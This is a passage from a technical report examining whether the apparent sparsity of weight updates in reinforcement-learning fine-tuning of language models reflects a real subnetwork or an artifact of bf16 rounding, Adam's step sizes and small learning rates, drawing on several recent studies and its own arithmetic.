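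These numbers reverse the emphasis of the 2025 paper. The two kinds of training still differ after the correction for size, but supervised fine-tuning is the unusual one. It concentrated its changes on the singular values, while reinforcement learning showed no sign of avoiding them. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues write that the correction "changes the interpretation of the initial observation without overturning it". Reinforcement learning still leaves the spectrum stable, but this no longer supports the claim that it is biased towards keeping it stable.

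Rounding to bf16 scatters small errors across a matrix, which could pull the score of a small update toward 1, so fp32 master weights would give a cleaner test (this is the report's inference). The supervised stage, which trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on the outputs of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, is also an extreme example, and Qi and colleagues single it out as an outlier in their collection. Across all their chains, the singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999, for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling of the spectrum, but such scaling would raise the *ISO* score.

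Qi and colleagues found no clean separation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in how much of the update went to the singular values. In one chain with controlled training, the two methods gave updates "nearly identical in both direction and magnitude". This comes closest to a comparison at equal norm, and it counts against a bias peculiar to reinforcement learning, though it is a single case. The order of training also seems to matter. Updates from the two methods were much more alike when both started from the same base model than when reinforcement learning came second, as it did in both Qwen3-8B comparisons.

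The methods do differ when the learning rate is held equal, but the evidence points to another cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight models with LoRA, which confines the update to a small add-on matrix. At low learning rates, GRPO rotated the add-on's directions faster than supervised fine-tuning did. They then changed supervised fine-tuning into GRPO in stages. Training on the model's own correct answers still behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting the group's mean reward made it behave like GRPO, even though the answers came from a fixed set. The difference therefore did not require fresh on-policy answers, which are central to the first gate. The result concerns directions within the add-on rather than the dominant directions of the pretrained weights, so it does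 not test the second gate directly.

The claim that a model's gains depend little on changes to its singular values has held up better than the claim about preference. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues restored a trained model's original singular values but kept its new directions, and the model retained most of its gains. Qi and colleagues removed the part of each update that changes the singular values. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped, the model stayed within 4.3 points of the score it reached with the full update on mathematics tests. Ten of the 25 cases were supervised fine-tuning, so the result applies to post-training in general, not just to reinforcement learning.

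*SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a paper on sending weight updates between machines, uses the theory's three gates to explain why a nearly dense fp32 update becomes a sparse bf16 one. But its conclusion attributes the sparsity to "the small-step, low-precision regime" and leaves out the geometry of the pretrained model. Miahi and Belilovsky also explain the sparsity using only small steps and low precision.

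## The view that rounding and small learning rates produce the sparsity

In February 2026, Miahi and Belilovsky presented PULSE, a system for keeping the answer-generating machines up to date without sending them the whole model after every step. It sends only the bf16 values that have changed since the last transfer. The receiving machines must end up with an exact copy of the trainer's bf16 values, so the researchers counted any bitwise difference as a change, with no tolerance.

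They trained five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO on competition mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. They explain this by comparing how far Adam moves a weight in one step with how far the weight must move before its bf16 value changes. This explanation doesn't require a special subnetwork or steering by the pretrained model.

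### Step size and rounding threshold

By the spacing formula, the rounding threshold for a weight w is

threshold = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 8)

This is more than |w|/512 and at most |w|/256, depending on where |w| falls between two powers of two. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the same range for weights stored only in bf16. These weights lose every update smaller than |w|/512, and some lose updates of up to |w|/256.

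Adam's step, η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), is usually close in size to the learning rate η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ shrinks while √v̂ does not, so the step is smaller.

A step can exceed η when large gradients follow a long quiet period, because m̂ reacts faster than v̂. Miahi and Belilovsky prove a limit on this:

1. m̂ is a weighted average of past gradients, and v̂ is a weighted average of their squares.
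2. With PyTorch's default settings, each past gradient counts at least 1/100 as much in v̂ as it does in m̂.
3. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so v̂ is at least m̂²/100.
4. The step therefore cannot exceed 10η.

With β₂ = 0.95, which many developers use for language models, the step is limited to about 1.4η. Under the default settings, the step reached only 6.57η even with an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones.

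At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.025 crosses its threshold of 0.000061 after about 61 full-size steps in the same direction. The table gives the same calculation for other weights. All figures are this report's arithmetic.

| Weight | Rounding threshold | Steps needed in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.00000095 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | 31 |
| 0.025 | 0.000061 | 61 |
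| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 244 |
| 1.0, moving down | 0.0020 | 1,950 |
| 1.0, moving up | 0.0039 | 3,900 |

The median weights in Miahi and Belilovsky's five models range from 0.010 to 0.018, so they would need 31 to 61 steps at this learning rate. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues derived nearly the same relation in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Hugging Face, April 2026). They used |w|/256 for every weight, which gives 39 steps for a weight of 0.01.

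### Do the counts match the arithmetic?

Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003. At that rate, one full-size step should change only weights smaller than about 256 × 0.000003, or 0.00077. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in their models are larger than this, so they should keep their values at each step. In their measurements, about 99% did. They attribute part of the difference to gradients that keep changing sign, which make Adam's steps smaller than the learning rate.

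They did not measure those steps directly, but Singh's experiments suggest that small steps are common. In supervised training without master weights, at a learning rate of 0.0001, only 12% of the trained weights in one model were too large to be changed by a step equal to the learning rate. Yet rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates, so most steps must have been much smaller than the learning rate. If a weight's gradients are equal in size and random in sign, Adam's typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate (this report's arithmetic). The learning rate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the usual step than to an average.

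At Adam's first step, m̂ is the gradient and √v̂ is its size, so nearly every weight with a gradient moves by exactly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.000001, that step can change only weights smaller than about 0.0005 (again this report's arithmetic). Dirhoussi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model at that rate, and 0.96% of its bf16 weights changed at the first step. The average over the 100-step run was 0.29%. Gradients that disagree from one batch to the next would lower the percentage, but so would a declining learning rate.

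Gao and Gao used the mechanism to predict what share of weights would change at each step. They measured how |m̂|/√v̂, which is computed from Adam's averages, varied in a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model and calculated how often the resulting step would exceed |w|/256. At a learning rate of 0.000001, they predicted 0.3% to 0.7% of weights per step and measured 0.4% to 0.5%. The prediction had the right order of magnitude even though the formula assumes that every master weight starts on a bf16 value, and so omits weights that earlier steps have already moved close to a boundary.

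Sparsity also varies with the learning rate within a single run. When Miahi and Belilovsky raised the rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, sparsity fell from near 100% to about 98%. It recovered over the next 20 to 30 steps, which they attribute to Adam's averages settling. Using fresh on-policy answers made little difference. Per-step sparsity stayed above 98.5% even when the model trained on the same batch of answers for up to 32 steps before generating new ones.

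### The same update in two formats

Later work on sending weights between machines found similar proportions in larger models. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for models with up to a trillion weights and reports that 1% to 2% of bf16 values change per step. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that at least 98% of bf16 values were unchanged per step in four models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

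They also counted changes in the fp32 master weights of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model under five reinforcement-learning setups, including GRPO and training on agent tasks. On average, each step changed 99.4% to 99.7% of the fp32 entries but only 0.60% to 0.70% of the bf16 entries. The update was therefore sparse only in the bf16 copy, and an unchanged bf16 value doesn't show that the weight was untouched.

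However, the fp32 count alone does not prove that almost every weight received a learning signal, because it also includes changes from AdamW's routine shrinking of the weights. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and weight decay of 0.1, this shrinkage is one ten-millionth of the weight, enough to change any ordinary fp32 value (this report's arithmetic). The gradient counts are better evidence because Miahi and Belilovsky set weight decay to zero.

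A tiny nonzero gradient noticeably shrinks Adam's step only when it is not much larger than ε, which is typically 10⁻⁸. Miahi and Belilovsky consider gradients far below ε rare in reinforcement learning.

The 30-billion-weight model is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Training still changed nearly all of the expert tensors, the arrays that hold the experts' weights. Over ten consecutive steps, 98% of these tensors had at least one changed bf16 entry at every step, and only 14 (0.46%) had none at any step. The zeros therefore lie mostly within tensors that training changed, which matches the scatter across layers that Mukherjee and colleagues observed.

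### How small movements accumulate

Master weights keep movements that are too small to show in the bf16 copy. Whether these movements eventually become visible depends on how consistent their direction is. After n steps of size s in the same direction, a weight has moved n × s. If the steps go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical net movement is only √n × s.

At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.025 that needs 61 steps in the same direction to reach the threshold typically needs about 61², or 3,700, steps in random directions. A weight of 1.0 moving up would need about 15 million random steps (this report's arithmetic, assuming full-size steps).

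Because small updates accumulate, nearly all weights can look unchanged at each step while many look changed at the end. Suppose every weight in a model is near 0.025 and moves steadily by 0.000001 per step. The bf16 spacing there is about 0.000122, so each weight's bf16 copy changes about once every 122 steps. On average, 0.8% of the copies change per step, for a per-step sparsity of 99.2%. But after about 122 steps every copy has changed, so the sparsity between the first and last checkpoints is zero.

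Suppose the same weights move at random instead. After 400 steps, a typical weight has moved a net 0.00002, about a third of the threshold, and more than 99% of weights still match their starting values (both cases are this report's arithmetic). Real training mixes steady and cancelling movements in weights of many sizes, so the 36% to 92% sparsity that Zhu and colleagues found between published checkpoints is compatible with about 99% sparsity per step.

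Net weight changes in at least some published models seem to be close to the rounding threshold. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training moved each weight by about one bf16 step in two reinforcement-learning versions of Olmo 3 7B, one trained on mathematics and one on code. If so, many weights end up just above or below the threshold, and a modestly longer run could noticeably lower the measured sparsity (this report's inference).

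Miahi and Belilovsky also compared weights several steps apart. Sparsity stayed above 98% over 8 steps and at about 97% or higher over 32. If each step changed a fresh random 1% of the weights, about 27% would have changed after 32 steps (this report's arithmetic), so most changes must recur in the same places or reverse.

*SparseRL-Sync* reports that by the tenth step, 72% to 77% of the entries that changed in a typical tensor had also changed at an earlier step. If the positions were random, the figure would be about 6% (this report's arithmetic). The paper describes a persistent "hot" set of weights. Rounding would produce such a set even if those weights had no special role, because the smallest weights can change at almost every step, and a master weight near a rounding boundary can cross it repeatedly. A fixed subnetwork would also produce this recurrence, so distinguishing the two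 explanations requires taking weight size into account.

It is unclear whether the multi-step figures from PULSE come from runs with fp32 master weights. Miahi and Belilovsky describe these weights as part of the standard setup, but their appendix calls the main results "pure BF16". Without master weights, small steps could not accumulate, which would raise sparsity over longer intervals. The per-step result does not depend on this, because in a separate run with master weights, on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, more than 99.4% of bf16 values stayed the same at each step. For comparisons over many steps, data from runs with confirmed master weights would be more reliable.

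### Normalization layers

The large rounding threshold near 1 could explain why normalization layers look almost untouched. The weights in these layers, called gains, usually start at 1.0. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a gain still at 1.0 needs 1,950 steady steps down or 3,900 up to change, and many reinforcement-learning runs are much shorter than that.

However, pretraining can move gains away from 1, and a gain of 0.1 needs only about 244 steps to show a change. The explanation therefore depends on the gains' actual values, which published accounts of the unchanged layers do not appear to give. How close to 1 the gains must be depends on the run. If each step is no larger than the learning rate, a weight moves at most about 0.0002 in 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005, roughly the scale of the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. That is too little to change a gain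 above about 0.06. After 1,000 steps at 0.000001, gains above about 0.5 would still look unchanged (both limits are this report's arithmetic).

Rounding is thus enough to explain the unchanged normalization gains in short runs, unless the gains are unusually small. It is a weaker explanation for runs of several thousand steps, in which steady movement could change the stored value of even a gain of 1.0. The gains would look the same in the published files whether they moved slightly or stayed still, so their unchanged values are not evidence that reinforcement learning avoids normalization layers.

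*SparseRL-Sync* reports that about 5% to 6% of all tensors had no changed bf16 entry at a typical step. Normalization tensors are plausible candidates because they are small and may hold large values, but the paper does not identify the unchanged tensors.

### The lag of the bf16 copy

If a weight's master value changes for dozens of steps before its rounded copy does, the copy reflects an earlier point in training. Gao and Gao estimate the delay at 50 to 150 steps for their 1.7-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 0.000001. The delay depends on the weight's size. By the threshold arithmetic, a weight of 0.0004 is hardly delayed, while a weight of 0.1 can be hundreds of steps behind. If the trainer sent old checkpoints instead, every weight would be delayed equally.

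The usual checks in training software do not detect this lag because they compare the probabilities that the trainer and the answer-generating machines assign to the same text, and both use bf16 weights. Gao and Gao found that these log probabilities differed by only about 0.01 per token on average. When they ran the fp32 master weights and compared them with the bf16 copy, the average difference grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics and about 0.45 on logic puzzles. A difference of 0.45 means that one model gives a token nearly 1.6 times the probability that the other does (this report's arithmetic).

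Movements too small to change a weight's bf16 value can therefore matter when added up across the whole model, which counts against the claim that weights with unchanged bf16 values are inert. But these movements are not necessarily useful. In one coding run, the bf16 copy solved 59.8% of the test problems after about 100 steps, while the master weights at the same step solved 9.1%. Training had scored only answers from the bf16 copy, so the rewards did not directly measure the effect of the extra movement in the master weights.

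### What the explanation leaves open

The numerical view explains how many weights show a change, but much less about what training did to those weights or why some gradients keep their direction while others keep reversing. It also does not imply that updates have no structure, or that every weight matters equally to the model's behaviour. A weight can have a nonzero gradient at every step and still contribute almost nothing to the reward.

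The derivation also does not depend on reinforcement learning. The same threshold applies in supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast in sparsity between the two methods needs a separate test at matched learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky also limited their account to Adam-style optimizers and did not measure sparsity under SGD.

Under this account, if steps are similar in size and equally steady, the smallest weights should show changes first, and larger ones should follow as training continues. An update mask would then partly reflect weight sizes before training, and two runs from the same starting model could share many changed positions even if they had learned different things. Among weights of the same size, those with steadier gradients should show changes first, so a mask could still contain information about the task after correcting for size.

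## Does the sparsity remain when precision changes?

If reinforcement learning leaves most weights alone, they should stay unchanged in any number format, but if rounding hides small movements, a finer format should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues also expect hidden movements to appear, with the larger ones concentrated in regions that depend on the pretrained model. Researchers have tested these predictions by changing the format, the rounding rule and the learning rate. An update's apparent sparsity also depends on how far apart two stored values must be to count as different.

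### What counts as a change

In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues measure sparsity again in 12 models, using tolerances finer than their usual 0.00001, down to 0.00000001. The finest tolerance is nearly a test of exact equality, because neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00000001 apart only for weights below about 0.000002. The table shows seven of the models. This report calculated the 0.000002 figure and the table's last column.

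| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 | Share of changed weights that the looser rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% | 77% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% | 22% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% | 7% |
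| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% | 1% |

The looser rule misses about six of every seven changed weights in the KTO model but almost none in DeepSeekMath. It can miss changes only in weights below about 0.002, so it distorts the count most in models with many small weights that moved very little.

The headline claim of a subnetwork containing 5% to 30% of the weights depends on the choice of tolerance. The low end of that range comes from the KTO model and Tülu 3 70B. At the finest tolerance, training changed 28% of the KTO model's weights and 12% of Tülu 3 70B's, and the share across all 12 models ranges from 12% to 50%.

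The relative test that Zhu and colleagues use counts a weight as unchanged if

|w_after − w_before| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w_before|, |w_after|)

Two bf16 values can pass this relative test only if they are identical. Between one power of two and the next, bf16 values are spaced 1/128 of the lower power apart, and none is more than twice that power. Two different values therefore differ by at least 1/256 of the larger one (about 0.0039), which is nearly four times what the test allows. Under this test, 53.8% of DeepScaleR's weights are unchanged, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 77.9%. A different counting rule may explain the gap.

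Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed tolerance can err in both directions, but only one of their two examples applies to published bf16 files. In the example that applies, a weight near 0.000001 can double and still pass as unchanged under the 0.00001 rule, even though more than 100 bf16 values lie between the old value and the new one. In the other, 1024.001 and 1024.002 count as different although both round to 1024. A bf16 file cannot contain either number, because bf16 values between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart. When both files are in bf16, a fixed tolerance can therefore miss changes but cannot report false ones (this report's reasoning), so it can only overstate sparsity.

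Zhu and colleagues used exact counting and still found far more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore exists without the looser tolerance, though that tolerance exaggerates it.

### One training run, four formats

The cleanest test of rounding keeps the training the same and changes only the format in which the weights are compared. The fp32 and bf16 counts in *SparseRL-Sync* come from such a test. For the GRPO run, the paper also compares the weights in fp16, a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits, and FP8, an 8-bit format with fewer fraction bits than bf16. Each update in that run changed an average of 99.46% of the values in the fp32 master weights, 2.43% in fp16, 0.61% in bf16, and 0.07% in FP8.

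A researcher with only the FP8 files would conclude that the update changed fewer than one weight in a thousand, while one with the master weights would conclude that it changed nearly all of them. Gao and Gao cite a similar contrast from a study of on-policy distillation with several teachers, in which 97% of the master weights changed but only 7% to 11% of their bf16 values did.

### Training in a finer format

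Changing the format during training is a different kind of test, because the model learns from answers generated with the rounded weights. A finer format can therefore affect both the training and the number of weights counted as changed.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) considered sparse updates as one possible reason why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and traced the sparsity they saw to bf16. When they repeated the training in fp32, the models performed identically but "without any sparsity in their weight updates".

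This result contradicts the claim that most weights are untouched, and it concerns whole training runs rather than single steps. The settings listed for the language-model experiments include no weight decay, so AdamW's shrinking of the weights should not explain the dense changes. But the evidence is limited, because Shenfeld and colleagues give no percentages for either format and do not state which tasks or how many runs they compared. Zhu and colleagues cite the result, as do Miahi and Belilovsky, so both papers' statements about fp32 rest on the same brief report.

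The learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00005, 10 to 50 times the common setting of 0.000001. At those rates, with fp32 master weights, a weight of 0.025 would need at most about six steps in the same direction to change its bf16 value. The sparse runs may therefore have updated bf16 weights directly, which would have permanently discarded small steps. If so, the switch to fp32 changed which updates were kept as well as which were visible (this is the report's inference).

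Nazemi and colleagues give a better-documented comparison of bf16 and fp16. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 1,460 competition mathematics problems, with fp32 master weights and a learning rate of 0.000001. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 512 problems, and the trainer used them for four optimizer steps. They also made the answer-generating software and the trainer compute exactly the same probabilities from the same weights, to remove another known source of numerical problems.

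Because fp16 has three more fraction bits than bf16, its rounding threshold is one-eighth as large for weights of ordinary size. If rounding determines how many weights change, about eight times as many should change in fp16. The ratios in this table were calculated for this report.

| Optimizer step | Changed since the start, bf16 | Changed since the start, fp16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% | 4.65% | 8.0 |
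| 2 | 0.77% | 6.14% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1.07% | 8.49% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1.16% | 9.21% | 7.9 |

The match is very close, and a fixed subnetwork gives no reason to expect an eightfold difference. The ratio is not always eight, since the *SparseRL-Sync* figures differ by a factor of about four. More than 90% of the fp16 weights still matched their starting values after four steps, as expected when the threshold for a typical weight is several times the learning rate.

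The bf16 run also learned more slowly, needing more rounds to reach a given reward. The two formats differ in range as well as resolution, so Nazemi and colleagues simulated formats that kept bf16's eight exponent bits but had 8, 9 or 10 fraction bits. Each added bit sped up learning, and the version with 10 closely matched fp16, which suggests that bf16's lower resolution slowed learning, rather than its range. They didn't measure sparsity in these simulated formats, but by the threshold arithmetic, each added bit should roughly double the small share of weights that visibly change per step.

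Larger steps can also carry weights past the bf16 threshold. Zhu and colleagues report that the sparsity "largely disappears" when they raise the learning rate, but they give neither the rates nor the resulting percentages. Changing the learning rate is also harder to interpret than changing the format, because a higher rate alters what the model learns. Nazemi and colleagues found that doubling the bf16 learning rate to 0.000002 made rewards rise about as fast as in fp16 at 0.000001. But at average rewards above 0.7, the bf16 model's KL divergence from its starting behaviour was about 1.5 times that of the fp16 model at the same reward.

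### Stochastic rounding

Ordinary rounding always picks the nearest bf16 value. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbours at random and favours the closer one. For a master weight w between neighbours w⁻ and w⁺,

probability of choosing w⁺ = (w − w⁻) / (w⁺ − w⁻)

probability of choosing w⁻ = (w⁺ − w) / (w⁺ − w⁻)

Stochastic rounding moves a master weight w to one of the two nearest bf16 values at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result is exactly w. Suppose a master weight starts at the bf16 value 0.0250244 and rises by 0.000001. The next bf16 value is about 0.000122 higher. Ordinary rounding leaves the bf16 copy unchanged, while stochastic rounding has about a 0.8% chance of moving it up. If 1,000 weights of this size rise by the same amount, about eight copies move up by a full spacing, and the total movement of the copies matches that of the master weights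 on average (this report's arithmetic).

Nazemi and colleagues used this rule to make the bf16 copy and kept the rest of the recipe the same. Rewards then rose as fast as in fp16 for models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion weights, without the extra drift that came with the higher learning rate. The format still had only 7 fraction bits, so the improvement came from small weight changes reaching the copy on average.

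Gao and Gao use stochastic rounding and also have the trainer compute its gradients on exactly the copy that generated the answers. Without the second change, some of their runs collapsed. Nazemi and colleagues likewise found that using stochastic rounding only on the answer-generating side was not enough.

With stochastic rounding, 2% to 15% of the bf16 values changed per step in Gao and Gao's experiments, compared with 0.4% to 0.5% under ordinary rounding. Some of these changes are random, so the higher figure does not give a better map of where training acted. If a master weight stays midway between two bf16 values and the software randomly rounds it again at each step, its bf16 copy changes half the time. An update mask made from such copies would mix changes caused by training with random ones, so stochastic rounding is more useful for testing whether hidden movements affect learning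 than for locating them (this report's reasoning).

### Do the hidden movements matter?

Gao and Gao tested whether dense fp32 changes affect the model's performance, using 64 logic problems set on an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. They compared a model that ran its fp32 weights with one that ran a bf16 copy. A single optimizer step at a learning rate of 0.000001 raised the fp32 model's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84. The bf16 copy stayed at 0.19 across three successive steps.

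Such a large jump is plausible at the start of training, when Adam moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate. Each movement is tiny, but together they can change the output considerably. One step is unlikely to have taught the model logic and may mainly have brought out an ability it already had (this is the report's inference). The experiment is also small, and the effect was slower in a full training run. With stochastic rounding, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 0.12 to 0.79 by step 19, compared with only 0.22 with ordinary rounding.

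Hidden weight changes can also make a model worse. Gao and Gao compared saved master weights with their bf16 copies in nine runs that used ordinary rounding. In five runs, the two versions' scores differed by at least 12 percentage points at some checkpoint, and in two they still differed by that much at the end. The largest gap was about 50 points, in the coding run where the master weights scored 9.1%. The gaps fluctuated, and a set of master weights could score 30 points below its copy at one checkpoint and match it 50 steps later.

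The format in which a developer publishes the model then affects more than file size. Gao and Gao converted the saved master weights from two coding runs and one arithmetic-puzzle run into several formats:

| Task and rounding during training | bf16 | fp16 | FP8 made from bf16 | FP8 made from fp16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, ordinary rounding | 58.5% | 16.5% | 60.4% | 28.1% |
| Arithmetic puzzles, ordinary rounding | 21.9% | 10.2% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
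| Coding, stochastic rounding | 64.6% | 62.2% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

Converting to bf16 removes small weight changes that the answer-generating model never used, while fp16 keeps more of them. The fp16 version of the first coding model averaged 1,679 tokens per answer, compared with 344 for the bf16 version. With stochastic rounding, the master weights and their copies scored within 3 points of each other at every checkpoint in 12 runs.

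A zero in a bf16 weight difference is much better evidence about the published model than about its training. If both models are run in bf16, a weight with zero difference cannot itself make them behave differently. But that weight may still have moved during training, and many such movements together may have strongly affected the master weights.

These results seem to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' report that fp32 made no difference to performance. Timing may explain part of the difference. In Nazemi and colleagues' experiments, bf16 trailed early on competition mathematics but usually caught up, so a comparison at the end of training could miss the delay. The effect also varies by task. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, Gao and Gao's method finished more than one point ahead in 18, within one point in six, and behind in one. The mean gain was 6.1 points. Their models had at most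 7 billion total weights, and most had 4 billion or fewer. Gao and Gao ran several settings only once.

### The objection from fp32 optimizer states

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity, because verl, their training software, stores optimizer states and accumulates gradients in fp32. They conclude that sparsity "requires a consistent optimization bias" that concentrates visible changes in particular regions.

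Rounding can still hide small changes in the bf16 copy when the states are in fp32, so the conclusion does not follow, although the premise is correct. Nazemi and colleagues also used verl and kept both the master weights and the optimizer states in fp32, yet 98.84% of the bf16 weights matched their starting values after four steps. The *SparseRL-Sync* run shows the same difference between the master weights and the bf16 copy.

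An update can look sparse even if it doesn't favour any region of the model. Suppose training moves every weight by exactly 0.00001, starting from a bf16 checkpoint. Every weight above about 0.004 keeps its bf16 value, while every weight below about 0.002 changes. If most weights are above 0.004, the update looks sparse (this report's arithmetic).

The objection is right that precision alone does not explain the sparsity. Rounding hides only small weight changes, so a full explanation must also account for why net changes in reinforcement learning stay below the rounding threshold. Small learning rates, short runs, steps that cancel out and a bias set by the pretrained model could all contribute. Zhu and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, but this cannot separate the causes, because larger steps would make hidden changes visible whether or not they were concentrated in particular regions.

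The fp32 results are also compatible with such a bias. A weight that moves by 0.00000001 and one that moves by 0.001 both count as changed in fp32, so nearly every weight could move while a small group accounts for most of the total movement. Shenfeld et al. and *SparseRL-Sync* report whether fp32 weights changed, but not how the amount of movement varied across the network.

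## How much is due to the optimizer and learning rate

Rounding hides a weight's movement only if the movement is small. Under Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far a weight moves in one step, and developers usually choose lower rates for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. The sparsity might therefore come from these training settings rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

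### What Adam does to a map of changes

Suppose two weights start at 0.025. The first has a gradient of 0.001 at every step and the second has a gradient of 0.000001, so moving the first by a given amount changes the loss a thousand times as much. The table shows how far each weight moves in 100 steps, as calculated for this report with Adam's ε set to 10⁻⁸.

| | Gradient 0.001 | Gradient 0.000001 |
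|---|---|---|
| Movement under Adam, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000100 | 0.000099 |
| Change in the bf16 copy | 0.000122 | 0.000122 |
| Movement under SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Change in the bf16 copy | about 0.01 | none |

Under Adam, the two weights have the same entry in the weight difference, although one contributed about a thousand times as much to reducing the loss, so weights can't be ranked by importance from the size of their changes. SGD preserves the ranking, but rounding removes the smaller change from the bf16 copy.

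Adam's steps do vary with how steady a gradient is. If a weight's gradients have mean μ and variance σ², Miahi and Belilovsky estimate the step as roughly

η × |μ| / √(μ² + σ²)

A weight with a tiny but steady gradient can thus move further than one with a large gradient that keeps changing sign.

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues measured how unevenly Adam scales gradients. They calculated each weight's effective learning rate, η / (√v + ε), which is the rate SGD would need to take a step of similar size. At step 50 of a GRPO run on coding problems, with a nominal rate of 0.000001, most effective rates were between 1 and 10, but the full range was about 0.1 to 100, so Adam multiplied some gradients by about a thousand times as much as others.

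The paper argues that reinforcement learning needs this scaling less, because the standard deviation of √v across weights was 22 times higher in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. But multiplying every gradient by 22 would also raise that standard deviation 22-fold, and it would barely change Adam's steps. So the comparison doesn't show that gradients in reinforcement learning vary less across weights, relative to their size (this report's reasoning).

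### Clipping, the KL penalty and weight decay

Multiplying every gradient in a run by a constant c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so their ratio stays the same. Adam's step changes only because ε is added to √v̂ in the denominator. With ε = 10⁻⁸, reducing a steady gradient from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 shortens Adam's step by about 8%, whereas SGD's step would shrink by 90% (this report's arithmetic).

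This matters for the 2025 survey's finding that gradient clipping barely affects sparsity. Gradient clipping, unlike PPO's clipping of probability ratios, scales down the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit. If the scaling factor were the same at every step, Adam would almost cancel it. In practice the factor varies, so clipping can change how much each batch counts in Adam's averages, but it does not make all the updates proportionally smaller.

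The clipping limit may also be too high to matter. Mukherjee and colleagues set it at 10 in one experiment. The effective rates they later measured in a 1.7-billion-weight model suggest a total gradient norm well below 1 (this report's estimate), so a limit of 10 would rarely apply in a similar run. The numerical account also predicts a null result for clipping, so such a result cannot show that sparsity is intrinsic to reinforcement learning. The paper also gives no separate sparsity figure for clipping.

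In the same survey, the KL penalty changed sparsity by only one percentage point. The penalty adds a term to the gradient, so Adam does not cancel it in the same way. But when the reference is the starting model, that term is zero at first and grows only as the model moves away. Adam then normalizes the combined gradient, so the penalty mainly changes the direction and steadiness of the steps. The ablation suggests that the KL penalty was not the main cause of sparsity in that setup, but it does not show whether the sparsity comes from a real subnetwork or from small steps.

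Weight decay can mislead in the other direction, because AdamW's shrinking can change weights that received no learning signal. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and a decay setting of 0.1, decay alters fp32 values at every step but would need about 20,000 steps or more to change a typical bf16 value by itself. At a setting of 0.01, which Mukherjee and colleagues used when they compared gradients, each step shrinks a weight by only one hundred-millionth of its value, too little to change even an fp32 value if the software applies the decay as a separate multiplication (this report's arithmetic). The decay setting can therefore determine whether an fp32 map is dense, but it has little effect on a bf16 map.

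### Training with SGD instead

The most direct test of Adam's role is to replace it. In February 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using GRPO with four optimizers. One of them, RMSProp, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, as Adam does, but does not average the gradients themselves. Another, SGD with momentum, averages past gradients but does not rescale each weight's step.

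The mathematics runs used 35,000 problems and lasted about 270 steps. AdamW's learning rate was 0.000001 and SGD's was 0.1. Mukherjee and colleagues tried three rates between 0.001 and 0.1 for SGD with momentum, and two rates, 0.00001 and 0.000001, for RMSProp. They kept the best result for each optimizer.

They counted weights as unchanged within a tolerance of 0.00001. They also calculated each update's effective rank, the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of its squared size. They apparently expressed this number as a percentage of the maximum.

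| Optimizer | Unchanged, Qwen3 8B | Effective rank, 8B | Unchanged, Qwen3 1.7B | Effective rank, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 91.30% | 88.5 | 91.09% | 87.8 |
| RMSProp | 86.47% | 85.0 | 86.43% | 87.8 |
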